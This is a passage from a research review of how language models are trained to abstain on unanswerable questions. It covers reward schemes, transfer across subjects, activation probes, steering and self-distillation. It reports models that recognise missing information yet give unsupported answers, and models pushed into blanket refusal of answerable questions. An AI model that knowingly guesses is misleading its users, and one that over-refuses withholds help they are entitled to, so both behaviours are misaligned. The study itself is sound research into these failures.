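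In the 4B model, abstention rose almost as much on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, so the training mainly made the model more likely to abstain in general. The 14B model distinguished between them better. Its abstention rate rose by about five percentage points on unanswerable questions and one point on answerable ones. These gains are far smaller than those on SelfAware, partly because the scoring accepted many ways of abstaining and the models already abstained much more often before training.

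Li and colleagues also used SUM, but for imitation instead of reward. They trained models to imitate a larger model's written reasoning on about 23,000 unanswerable problems, along with about 57,000 solutions to sound problems. The models then went through ordinary RLVR on maths. Even after this, and without any hint in the prompt, the resulting 14B model abstained on 46% of AbstentionBench questions, compared with 23% for a model with only ordinary maths training.

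Training on SUM can evidently change behavior outside maths, but this version of the training also made the model abstain on many questions it should have answered. Its accuracy on answerable questions was 76.7%, compared with 85.2% for Li and colleagues' proposed method, which trains a model to judge which of two written solutions is more trustworthy. When the prompt mentioned abstention, the gap grew to 16 points.

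### A reward for saying what is missing

A bare "I don't know" gives the user little to work with, and a model can say it without having found the flaw in the problem. In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang (2026) therefore made most of the reward depend on the explanation. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to imitate about 4,600 responses that DeepSeek-V3 had written on a range of subjects. They then trained it with GRPO on SUM, with about 30% of the problems unanswerable.

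In one unanswerable problem, the model is given an equation for *x* and must find *x*² + *y*, but *y* is never defined. The model earns 0.3 for abstaining and a further 0.7 if it also explains that *y* is undefined. If it wrongly attributes the difficulty to *x*, it earns nothing extra. A second language model checks each explanation against a reference text.

On answerable problems, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" −1. This penalty changes the calculation from before. If the model would explain the flaw correctly, abstaining now earns *u* − (1 − *u*) on average, so it pays only when

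*u* > (1 + *p*) ÷ (2 + *p*).

For a problem the model would solve one time in twenty, the threshold rises from 5% to 51%, so difficulty alone is no longer a reason to abstain.

The penalty worked as intended on Abstain-Test, the researchers' own set of about 2,900 questions from eight subject areas. It reduced the trained model's rate of false abstention on answerable questions from 36% to 20%. Song and colleagues had no such penalty, which makes it more plausible that some of their models' refusals on factual questions were indiscriminate.

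The next table compares the original Qwen model with Abstain-R1. Abstain-Test draws on the same 12 parts of AbstentionBench as the imitation examples, plus the SUM test set. The researchers also used scores on the SUM part to choose which version of the model to carry forward from the imitation stage. Abstain-QA and SelfAware were not used in training.

| Test | Sources in training? | Refusal on unanswerable questions | False-abstention rate |
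|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test, all subjects | Yes | 9% → 68% | 19% → 20% |
| – maths | Yes | 6% → 69% | 5% → 0.4% |
| – world knowledge | Yes | 21% → 59% | 22% → 39% |
| Abstain-QA, all parts | No | 30% → 40% | 15% → 17% |
| – Carnatic (South Indian) music | No | 40% → 46% | 35% → 39% |
| – school and university subjects | No | 15% → 15% | 5% → 3% |
| – facts about well-known and obscure things | No | 36% → 61% | 9% → 12% |
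| SelfAware | No | 82% → 91% | Not measured |

On Abstain-Test, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly explained why rose from 0.6% to 55%. Abstain-R1 also refused more of these questions than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, which refused 52%. But DeepSeek-R1 had no special training on these sources, and it answered 79% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 57% for Abstain-R1.

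The average false-abstention rate barely moved because large changes in different subjects canceled out. Abstain-R1 almost stopped refusing answerable maths questions but refused nearly two in five answerable world-knowledge questions. A low false-abstention rate in maths is therefore a poor guide to the rate on factual questions, and Song and colleagues checked for over-abstention only on answerable maths problems in their experiment.

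The gains were smaller on the held-out tests. Nearly all the improvement on Abstain-QA came from the questions about things of varying fame, its third part, where refusals rose by 25 points and false abstention by only three. On Carnatic music, a subject that is rare in language models' training data, refusals rose by about six points and false abstention by four, so the model became slightly more cautious without getting much better at choosing when to abstain. It did not abstain more on the school and university subjects.

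SelfAware adds little evidence because the original model already refused 82% of the questions, and Zhai and colleagues, too, left out the answerable ones. The imitation examples also included questions from another dataset that have no known answer, so SelfAware tested abstention on new questions for a reason already covered in training.

Another version of Abstain-R1 provides better evidence of transfer from maths. To measure the value of the imitation stage, Zhai and colleagues trained this version without it, using only SUM, so every subject on Abstain-Test except maths was new to the model. It refused 65% of all unanswerable questions, compared with 9% for the original model, and its false-abstention rate fell from 19% to 12.5%.

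Those averages include maths questions, which make up about a third of Abstain-Test (calculated from the paper's figures for each subject). To reach 65% overall, this version must have refused at least 48% of the unanswerable questions on other subjects, even if it refused every unanswerable maths question. The original model refused 11% of the unanswerable questions outside maths. False abstention outside maths was at most 19%, down from 26%, whereas it would have risen if the model had simply learned to refuse every question outside maths.

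This result supports the claim of transfer more strongly than the SelfAware score does, because it covers answerable questions from the same subjects. Li and Gu likewise report gains in history and science after training on a single maths problem. But the test prompt in *Abstain-R1* included instructions for handling unanswerable questions, so the result holds only for users who give such instructions. Training on maths alone taught the model to abstain on many unanswerable questions from other subjects, but when it did so, it correctly explained what was wrong with the question only about 13% of the time, compared with 81% when training included the imitation stage.

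## Two experiments in which learned abstention did not carry over

After training on unanswerable maths problems, models refused more questions in other subjects, at least when the prompt invited them to. In two experiments with similar training methods, abstention did not carry over. In one, a small model trained on questions about dates almost stopped abstaining on other kinds of question. In the other, a model trained to say "I don't know" never did so when the prompt did not mention that option.

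### Earlier signs of poor transfer

Earlier work with simpler training methods had already raised doubts about transfer. In *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested a form of SFT that trained a model on its own answers to a set of questions, with the wrong answers replaced by an apology for not knowing enough. They then measured *abstain accuracy*, the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or abstained when its answer would have been wrong.

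When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, this was one of the strongest existing methods they tried. Abstain accuracy fell by as much as 33.8% when they changed the dataset or the model between training and testing. Changing the dataset is the fairer test of generalization, because a different model needs its own labels.

The method failed on Knowledge Crosswords, a set of difficult puzzles that link several facts. The model got most of the training puzzles wrong, so most of its training examples were apologies, and it learned to abstain on everything. In 2026, Luo and colleagues still cited Feng and colleagues' work as evidence that abstention tuning generalizes poorly, although that work predates the use of RLVR for abstention.

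### A model trained on questions about dates

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o who the actress Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. It named Pierre Fabre, but she was married to him from 1968 to 1974. The question comes from TimeQA, a dataset that pairs each question with a long passage. The easy set uses explicit dates, while the hard set uses vaguer expressions such as "early 1980s". Some questions in both sets have no answer for the period specified.

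Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate reasoning written by OpenAI's o1. The researchers had o1 work through a sample of questions and kept its reasoning for the 2,119 easy and 1,045 hard questions it answered correctly. In the second stage, they trained the model with GRPO, using four responses to each question. Every training prompt included an instruction to print "No Answer" if there was no correct answer.

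A response earned 0.5 for following the required format, plus a reward for its content:

| | Model says "No Answer" | Model gives an answer |
|---|---|---|
| **No answer exists** | 1 | 0 |
| **An answer exists** | 0 | Word overlap with the correct answer (0 to 1), plus 1 for an exact match |

The measure of overlap, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

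Training raised the model's exact-match score, which also counts correct abstentions, from 8% to 43% on the easy set and from 10% to 36% on the hard set. GPT-4o scored 40% and 30% with the same passages, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, scored 44% and 37%.

The gains in abstention were more modest. On the easy set, the trained model abstained on 123 of the 322 unanswerable questions, a recall of 38%, and on 228 of the 2,544 answerable ones, a false-abstention rate of 9%. On the hard set, the model abstained less after reinforcement learning than after SFT alone. The model still gave too many unsupported answers on the kind of question it had trained on, so it had little abstention to transfer.

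Training on easy questions helped with hard ones. The model trained on easy questions scored 30% on the hard set and 43% on the easy set, compared with 27% and 28% for the model trained on hard questions. These scores match those from a run that rewarded only word overlap. With the full reward, training on hard questions gave 36% on the hard set, so the advantage of training on easy questions may depend on the reward. Because the scores combine correct answers with correct abstentions, they do not show whether abstention transferred.

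### Tests on other kinds of question

To test outside TimeQA, Zhou and colleagues adapted two multiple-choice datasets, HellaSwag (common sense) and MMLU (school and professional subjects). They made 12% of the questions unanswerable by deleting the correct option, and deleted a wrong option from the rest. They also used 3,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, where each question is to be answered from a passage that often does not contain the answer.

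The table below gives abstention recall followed by the false-abstention rate, both calculated from the paper's counts. All training used the easy set. "SFT" is a separate run in which the models imitated short answers without reasoning.

| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, untrained | 15% / 15% | 8% / 6% | 83% / 71% |
| 1.5B, SFT | 18% / 9% | 12% / 8% | 69% / 45% |
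| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 2% / 0.1% | 3% / 0.1% | 1% / 0.3% |
| 7B, untrained | 3% / 3% | 7% / 3% | 13% / 1% |
| 7B, SFT | 14% / 8% | 17% / 5% | 69% / 22% |

The SFT results are more encouraging than Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that abstention is difficult to generalize. On SQuAD, the 7B model's recall rose by 57 points and its false-abstention rate by 21. The 1.5B model's recall fell, but its false-abstention rate fell further, so it separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than before. SQuAD resembles TimeQA, since in both the model has to look for an answer in a passage, and the gains on the two multiple-choice sets were much smaller. SFT on the hard set also helped the 7B model on SQuAD but hardly changed its recall on the multiple-choice sets.

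Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention on all three tests. In one SQuAD example, the passage says that pharmacies in the Netherlands often use a symbol called the Bowl of Hygieia. Asked which country no longer uses it, the model answered "Netherlands".

### When the reward favors guessing

The reward could explain this overconfidence, because a perfect answer earns twice as much as a correct abstention. With *u* again the chance that no answer exists and *p* the chance of an exact answer if one does, abstaining still earns *u* on average, but answering now earns 2(1 − *u*)*p*, ignoring partial credit for wrong answers. Abstaining pays when

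*u* > 2*p* ÷ (1 + 2*p*).

If the model would answer a question correctly half the time, it should abstain when the chance that no answer exists is above 50%. That threshold would be 33% if both responses earned 1, as they did in the maths experiment. If the model is certain what the answer would be, the threshold is 67%.

Partial credit for wrong answers raises the threshold further. One TimeQA question asks which position Carl Eric Almgren took after October 1969, and the correct answer is "Chief of the Army". The wrong answer "Commander of the Army" shares three of its four words and would earn about 0.75, compared with 1 for a correct abstention.

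But the double reward probably matters less than the small share of unanswerable questions, which made up only 12.4% of the easy training set. If a model cannot tell which questions are unanswerable, *u* is 0.124 for every question, and answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once *p* exceeds 7%. If the reward for a correct answer were only 1, the threshold would be 14%. The trained model gave exact answers to about 44% of the answerable test questions, so guessing would have had the higher expected reward under either rule.

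Zhou and colleagues also trained the model with the same reward on a set in which half the questions were unanswerable, and it abstained on every test question. This also fits the calculation. On such a set, a model that always abstains earns 0.5 per question and one that always answers earns *p*, so always abstaining earns more until the model can answer at least half the answerable questions exactly.

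A model that could distinguish the two kinds of question would have earned more than either blanket policy. The reward therefore explains whether a model that can't tell them apart mostly answers or mostly abstains, but not why it failed to learn the difference. The model may have been too small to compare dates reliably across a long passage. Or it may have learned to check dates, which would not help it detect that a passage lacks information about who stopped using a pharmacy symbol. The tests on other question sets may also have used the version of the model rewarded only for word overlap, as the transfer scores between the easy and hard sets apparently did. In that case, a perfect answer earned no more than a correct abstention, and the double reward did not contribute to the failure.

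### How training can get stuck

Another possible cause is the training algorithm. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* in between for a safe fallback, such as abstaining. With standard methods, including GRPO, the models often learned to choose the fallback every time. In a maze with an easily reached safe square, this happened at every value of *c* they tried from 0.3 upward, while at 0.1 the models almost never chose the fallback.

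They proved that the training signal shrinks as a model settles on one outcome. For example, if a model trained with GRPO abstains 95% of the time, all four responses in a group will be abstentions about 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and those groups provide no training signal. A model that drifts into always abstaining or always answering is therefore unlikely to change. This could explain both extremes that Zhou and colleagues saw.

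Arora and colleagues' alternative is to maximize

(1 − *c*) log(success rate) + *c* log(1 − error rate).

The first logarithm falls without limit as the success rate approaches zero, so training still strongly pushes a model that almost always abstains to solve problems. With *c* at 0.4, a standard method made Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstain on all its training problems, while the new objective led the model to solve 21% and abstain on 58%.

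These models were trained only on ordinary maths problems, with no unanswerable ones added. They learned to abstain when they were likely to fail. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the 4B model's error rate from 79% to 9% and lowered its success rate by only three percentage points.

Some of this caution carried over to AbstentionBench, which covers many other subjects, but the result depended on the wording of the prompt. Each prompt ended with a sentence that set the level of caution, and training had linked each sentence to a value of *c*. The average F1 score for abstention was 0.68 with the most cautious sentence, which told the model to avoid guessing, and 0.47 with a more optimistic one. An ordinary Qwen3-4B assistant without this training scored 0.59.

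### A model that abstained only when told it could

In the second failure, the prompt had no such sentence. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, on general-knowledge questions, maths problems and questions that call for long answers. A quarter of the maths problems were unanswerable ones from SUM, the collection used in the maths experiment.

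For short answers, a correct response earned 1, a wrong one 0, a refusal 0.1 and a badly formatted response −0.2. Answering therefore earned more reward on average than refusing if the model's overall chance of being right, (1 − *u*)*p*, exceeded 10%. Unlike the rewards for the maths and date questions, this scheme also gave a small reward for refusing when an answer existed.

A reward of only 0.1 for refusing can still have a large effect on training, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If one of four responses is a refusal and the other three are wrong, the refusal's normalized score is about +1.7 whether its reward is 0.1 or 1. This may be one reason why the models learned to refuse much sooner than they learned to answer more questions correctly.

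The main results suggest that abstention did transfer. Qwen3-4B's recall rose from 6% to 74% on unanswerable maths problems and from 54% to 97% on SelfAware, a set of factual and philosophical questions. The model also learned to decline about 30% of requests in FactScore, which tests long factual answers, although its refusal training used short ones.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the learned abstention depended on an instruction in the prompt. Half the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" if a question was unanswerable. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on the unanswerable questions fell to zero.

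A trained response can evidently become tied to a cue in the prompt. Without the cue, the model might still have detected that a question had no answer, but it did not act on this. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal did not become a general reasoning skill in this setup, and recommend that developers put an explicit instruction in the system prompt. A company that controls the prompt can easily do this, but it is of little help if someone else deploys the model without the instruction.

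The paper describes the experiment in only two short paragraphs, which do not name the model or the test or explain how the prompts were divided. If all the unanswerable questions were in the half with the instruction, the model was never trained to refuse without it. It may even have learned that questions without the instruction are always answerable.

If both halves contained unanswerable questions, the failure is more surprising, but reinforcement learning could still have caused it. A model that refuses only 1% of the time without the instruction will produce a refusal in about 8% of groups of eight responses, and the other groups contain no refusal to reward. With the instruction, refusals are common from the start, so nearly all the learning happens on prompts that include it.

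The scoring may also have contributed. Without the instruction, the prompt does not specify which phrase the test accepts. If the test accepted only "I don't know", a reply that correctly explained what was missing would have counted as wrong.

One setup also cannot show that abstention always depends on a cue. As the previous section described, models that imitated reasoning about unanswerable maths problems abstained more on other subjects without a hint in the prompt, and Li and Gu found unprompted transfer after training on a single problem. Researchers often leave the question open by keeping the cue in their tests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), for instance, uses a prompt that permits abstention when testing two methods that train models to abstain, and an answer-only prompt for others.

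### Which differences could explain the results

| | Song and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, instruction removed | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.5B to 8B | 1.5B | Not stated (4B or 7B in the main experiments) | 1.7B and 4B |
| Unanswerable training questions | 10% | 12% (easy set) | 25% of maths problems in the main experiments | None added |
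| Reward for a correct answer | 1 | Up to 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a correct abstention | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | *c*, from 0 to 0.8 |
| Prompt invites abstention | In training and testing | In training | In half of training, not in testing | Varying levels of caution |
| Abstention on new kinds of question | 94–99% on SelfAware (7B Qwen models) | 1–3% | 0% | F1 of 0.47 to 0.68 |

The date experiment more plausibly failed because of model size than because of the share of unanswerable questions. The maths experiment succeeded with a slightly smaller share, so the share cannot by itself explain the failure, and the 1.5B model that Song and colleagues trained also learned little from a 10% share.

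But when half of that model's training problems were unanswerable, it refused nearly all the unanswerable test questions and still solved about 43% of the answerable ones, down from a peak of 49%. Zhou and colleagues' model, which was the same size and trained with the same share of unanswerable questions, abstained on everything. The reward can't explain this difference, because Zhou and colleagues doubled the reward for correct answers, which should have made blanket abstention less likely. Missing information may be easier to detect in a maths problem than in a long passage. The two teams also used different algorithms, and Zhou and colleagues' learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the model, was ten times that of Wang and colleagues. Larger steps could have pushed the model into always abstaining before it learned to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable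 ones.

The test prompt is the most likely cause of the second failure. Wang and colleagues' models abstained on most unanswerable questions in the main experiments, but on none once the instruction about abstaining was removed. The size of the reward is a less likely cause, because the main experiments succeeded with a reward of only 0.1 for a refusal. To test whether models can learn to abstain without the instruction, researchers would have to reward abstention on unanswerable questions in prompts that never mention it, and start with a model that already abstains on such prompts often enough to earn the reward.

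## Models that notice missing information and answer anyway

In one maths problem, the price of a payphone call drops to $0.20 per minute after 16 minutes, and the question is what a 36-minute call costs. The last 20 minutes cost $4, but the problem doesn't give the rate for the first 16. According to Li and Gu, reasoning models typically identify the missing rate within a few sentences of their written reasoning, then assume one, go over the alternatives at length and end with an exact price.

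A model that fails to abstain may have failed to detect the missing information or failed to act on it. In the payphone response, the model detected the missing information but answered anyway. If a model already detects missing information in many subjects, a little training in one of them might be enough to make it act on that information in all of them. Otherwise, it may have to learn detection subject by subject.

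### Evidence from the written reasoning

Li and Gu tested Qwen3-4B on 404 unanswerable questions to measure how often it noticed a problem and answered anyway. Another language model, which saw the question and the reasoning but not the final answer, judged whether the reasoning identified a gap, an ambiguity or an inconsistency that ruled out a single supported answer. Hesitation alone did not count. The reasoning identified such a problem on 316 questions (78%), but Qwen3-4B still gave an unsupported answer to 135 of them. It failed on about 214 questions in all, so its reasoning had identified the problem in nearly two thirds of its failures.

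One of these questions asks for the total cost of John's physical therapy, which lasted six weeks at $125 an hour. The model notes in its reasoning that the number and length of the sessions are missing, but decides that the answer is probably supposed to be a number. It replies with $750 and states that this assumes one hour a week. Li and Gu count this as a failure, although the user can see the assumption and correct it. Some of the 135 answers may therefore be less misleading than the count suggests.

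The judge also missed some cases where the model recognized a flaw in the question. One physics question asks for "its oscillation frequency" without saying what "it" is. The model noted in its reasoning that the question didn't specify a system, but the judge recorded that the model had not recognized the flaw.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on problems from SUM, the collection of spoiled maths problems described earlier. The prompt allowed "I don't know", but the models failed either by making up the missing detail or by repeatedly returning to the same point, such as an operation the problem never defined, until they reached the 10,000-token limit.

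The researchers interrupted the failed responses at intermediate points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular responses, the model could then abstain correctly. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason in both kinds of failure. But that question tells the model that the problem has a flaw, which makes the flaw easier to find than it would be unprompted. A long response also has many stopping points, so a model that occasionally abstains could do so correctly at one of them by chance.

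### How to build a probe or a direction

A model may also register that something is missing without writing it down. To test for this, researchers use the model's activations, which form a list of numbers, *h*, for each token at each layer. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*θ* · *h*).

Here *θ* is the list of weights, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* trained such probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, using activations from 1,000 random positions in the reasoning on each problem. It averaged the probe's predictions over the reasoning so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most of the models.

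A *linear direction* needs no training beyond two averages:

*d* = mean(*h* on unanswerable questions) − mean(*h* on answerable questions).

A new question's score is how far its activations extend along *d*. Suppose a model had only two activations, with averages of (4, 2) on unanswerable questions and (1, 2) on answerable ones. Then *d* is (3, 0), so only the first activation affects the score. A question with activations (3, 7) scores 3. If the threshold were 2.5, halfway between the average scores of 4 and 1, the question would be classified as unanswerable.

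Researchers often report the quality of such scores as an *AUROC*, the chance that a random unanswerable question scores higher than a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A high AUROC shows that a simple calculation on the activations can tell the two groups apart. It doesn't show that the model uses this information when it responds. The score may also reflect differences other than answerability, such as length or difficulty. In *You Only Pass Once*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) made some questions unanswerable by replacing their context with unrelated text. By layer 11, a direction in the activations could separate these questions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.905. The researchers consider layer 11 too early for a judgment about whether the information is sufficient, and they attribute the separation to traces left by the editing.

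If the model has just written that information is missing, a probe applied during reasoning may only be detecting the effect of those words on the activations. This could explain part of the rise in the probe's accuracy as reasoning progresses. Using activations from before the first word of the response avoids this problem.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, used early activations from 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions were impossible to answer under the rules of mathematics or programming. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, and another applies a text operation to a number in Python, which causes an error. Models sometimes answered both as if they were ordinary questions.

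Before computing the direction, Du and Hu removed the 100 main patterns of variation among answerable prompts, which mostly reflect topic and format. The resulting direction separated possible from impossible questions with an average AUROC of 0.939. The same approach separated hard questions from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. Prompt length may explain part of it, because the AUROC was 0.799 on school maths problems matched for length.

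The signal was also present in six models before instruction tuning, with an average AUROC of about 0.98 on maths. Models therefore seem to learn to recognize these impossible problems before post-training.

### Whether one direction works on several datasets

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested transfer between four datasets in which a passage may or may not contain the answer. They computed directions at many layers and positions in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT. For each model, they kept the direction that, when added to the activations, most increased the probability of the first part of the word "unanswerable". For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the activations.

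On new questions from the dataset used to build them, the classifier detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction about 83%. On the other three datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction. A classifier can use any feature that separates the training examples, including features peculiar to one dataset. The direction is less able to fit those features because it is only the difference between two averages.

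Without changing the directions, Lavi and colleagues also tried them on questions that were unanswerable for other reasons. They reported these F1 scores:

| Test | Original threshold | Threshold reset for the new test |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware (no known answer, subjective or philosophical) | 46–57% | 71–79% |
| CREPE (false premises) | 36–46% | 59–62% |

Chance is 50% on a balanced test, so the directions transferred fairly well to SelfAware but little to questions with false premises. This would fit if the directions mainly measured whether a passage contained the answer. A question with a false premise can come with a complete and relevant passage, and the model still has to know that the premise is wrong.

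Du and Hu likewise warn against treating all unanswerable questions as one category. Directions derived from their maths and programming questions separated false-premise questions from sound ones with AUROCs ranging from 0.59, which is close to guessing, to 0.90, depending on the model.

### Whether the signal drives the response

Researchers test whether a direction affects behavior by adding it to the activations while the model writes, a method called *steering*, and checking whether the response changes. When Lavi and colleagues added their directions at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting the directions cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. Steering can therefore control how often a model abstains, but adding the directions at full strength makes the model treat the two groups almost the same.

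Lavi and colleagues' selection method may have contributed. They chose directions for their effect on the word "unanswerable", so a chosen direction could partly represent the tendency to give that reply instead of the evidence that should lead to it.

Du and Hu chose their direction without using its effect on the response. They then steered four models with it and compared the effect with that of a random direction of the same size. In Mistral-7B, adding the direction made the model treat valid questions as invalid 33 to 35 percentage points more often than the random direction did. Subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions it had previously flagged, by a margin of 38 to 44 points over the random direction. Both effects appeared in maths and programming.

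The other models gave uneven results. On programming questions, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B responded clearly to steering in both directions. On maths questions, Gemma responded clearly only to subtraction, and Qwen3-14B responded clearly to neither addition nor subtraction. Strong steering often made the output degenerate before it changed the decision. Language models helped label the responses, and the first author checked only the uncertain cases. The evidence best supports the conclusion that the signal can drive behavior in some models on questions with formal rules.

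Adding the direction had an effect of only 4 to 24 points on questions about a passage. Du and Hu could not measure the effect of subtracting it because the models already almost never abstained on those questions.

They attribute the failure to abstain to a weak connection between recognition and response. To support this, they computed a second direction from the model's behavior by taking the difference between responses that flagged an impossible question and responses that answered it. Its cosine with the recognition direction averaged 0.40, where 1 means the two directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. The overlap with the safety-refusal direction was much smaller, at 0.087.

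A probe can also help a model act on the signal without retraining. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* uses a probe to monitor the model's reasoning and encourages the model to abstain when the probe indicates the problem is unanswerable. On SUM, this raised abstention recall from 17% to 61% for the weakest of the five models and from 54% to 78% for the strongest. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by no more than 2.5 points. The probe was trained on other problems from the same collection, so these results show that the signal is useful but not that the method works in new subjects.

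### Agents that call tools they do not need

The same gap between detection and action can make a model ask for help it doesn't need. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six models tasks with optional tools, such as a calculator or a search function. Some tasks were easy, such as checking whether 29 is prime, while others required arithmetic on numbers in the trillions or facts about invented entities. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

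Sun and colleagues had each model attempt tasks without a tool and labeled the ones it failed as requiring one. A probe trained on 900 tasks could predict these labels from the model's activations before it responded, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96. The AUROC was still between 0.83 and 0.96 within each level of difficulty, so the probe was not only distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones.

Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked badly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool but did not produce a valid call. The researchers got better results by using the probe to choose the response's opening sentence, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points.

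Needless tool calls are closer to over-abstention than to unsupported answers, so this experiment does not show that the same signal would make an agent stop when information is missing. Unlike the passage questions, though, it provides evidence that each model's activations contained some information about its own limits, and not only about gaps in the prompt, because the label depended on what each model could do.

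### Good ranking with a badly placed threshold

A system that abstains needs a score and a threshold, and the two may transfer differently. Suppose answerable questions in the training subject score 1, 2 and 3, unanswerable ones score 5, 6 and 7, and the system abstains above a threshold of 4. In a new subject, all the scores are 4 points higher. The unanswerable questions still score higher than the answerable ones, so the AUROC is still 1. But every score is now above the threshold, so the system abstains on every question.

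Lavi and colleagues saw a milder version of this. After they reset the threshold for each dataset, directions from other datasets scored on average only 2.6% below those built on the same dataset. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) makes the same distinction for a score based on the model's own estimate of whether its answer is true. Applying a threshold set on one dataset to another changes which questions fall below it but not how the score ranks them.

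Luo, He and colleagues compared a fixed direction with two ways of training Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether a question is answerable. One used a small network that edited the model's activations. The other used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of weights added to the model. The table gives the share of questions that each method correctly classified as answerable or unanswerable, averaged over four datasets.

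| Method | Tested on the training dataset | Tested on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained editing network | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRA | 91.2% | 68.9% |
| Asking the original model | 71.3% (no training) | 71.3% (no training) |

On a new dataset, both trained methods did slightly worse than asking the original model whether the passage was sufficient. But the comparison gave the fixed direction an advantage, because it got a new threshold for each test dataset while the trained methods kept their learned decision rule.

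In a further experiment, the researchers trained the editing network to choose between two answers and "cannot answer" on questions about which explanation best fits two observations. They then tested it on HellaSwag, the common-sense questions used in the date experiment. Its probability of "cannot answer" still ranked the questions well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but with its learned decision rule it gave the right response, whether an answer or an abstention, on only 73% of them.

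A version trained on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, scored 68% on HellaSwag, while the original model scored 70% with the same three options. The trained version abstained on 27% of the answerable questions. A new threshold raised its score to 74%. Training on both datasets also raised the score to 74%, without a new threshold, and cut false abstention to 10%. This suggests that varied training data can help a model learn a decision rule that works on other datasets.

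Even so, with a new threshold the original model reached 78%, higher than either trained version. Most of the loss came from the decision rule, but training had not improved the score on the new questions either.

Resetting the threshold also requires information that developers may not have. The researchers set it so that the system abstained on a fixed share of questions, matched to the share that were unanswerable in the test. Nobody knows in advance what share of users' questions will be unanswerable.

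Model size mattered too. Qwen2.5-1.5B abstained on only 8% of unanswerable HellaSwag questions when trained on the first dataset, and on 70% of answerable ones when trained on MuSiQue. The model trained on questions about dates was the same size and showed similar extremes. Both failures were much milder at 7B, which makes it more likely that small model size contributed to the poor transfer in the experiment with dates.

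### Ten updates on one problem

If models already notice missing information, training might only need to change whether they answer. Li and Gu tested this with AbstentionOPSD, which trained models only on the payphone problem. OPSD stands for on-policy self-distillation, in which a model writes responses and learns by comparing its predictions on them with those of another copy of itself.

The teacher, the copy that provides the target, has fixed parameters and receives the two-sentence instruction described earlier, which permits abstention. The student, the copy being trained, receives only the problem and generates a response. At each token of that response, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for every possible next token.

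The training loss is

*L* = average over responses of (1 ÷ *T*) Σₜ *D*ₜ,

where *T* is the number of tokens in the response and *D*ₜ is the difference between the copies at token *t*:

*D*ₜ = Σᵥ *P*(*v*) log(*P*(*v*) ÷ *Q*(*v*)).

*P*(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* and *Q*(*v*) is the teacher's. This quantity is called the *reverse KL divergence*, and it is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that has a low probability under the teacher. For example, if the student assigns 70% to a word that introduces an assumption and 30% to one that leads to abstention, while the teacher assigns them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.7 log(0.7 ÷ 0.2) + 0.3 log(0.3 ÷ 0.8), or about 0.58. It is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

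Because the student writes the response, the correction applies where the student would start to guess. Dividing by *T* keeps long, circular responses from dominating training. Each of the ten updates used 32 new responses to the payphone problem. The method needed no correct answer and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

The test had 340 answerable and 404 unanswerable questions. Except in the rows marked "with the instruction", the models received no hint about abstaining.

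| Model and training | Correct abstention, unanswerable questions | Correct answers, answerable questions | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| – with the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| – trained on 1,120 mixed problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| – trained on 672 unanswerable problems | 83.4% | 89.1% | 1.2% |
| – trained on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |
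| Qwen3-8B, original | 47.8% | 92.1% | 0.0% |
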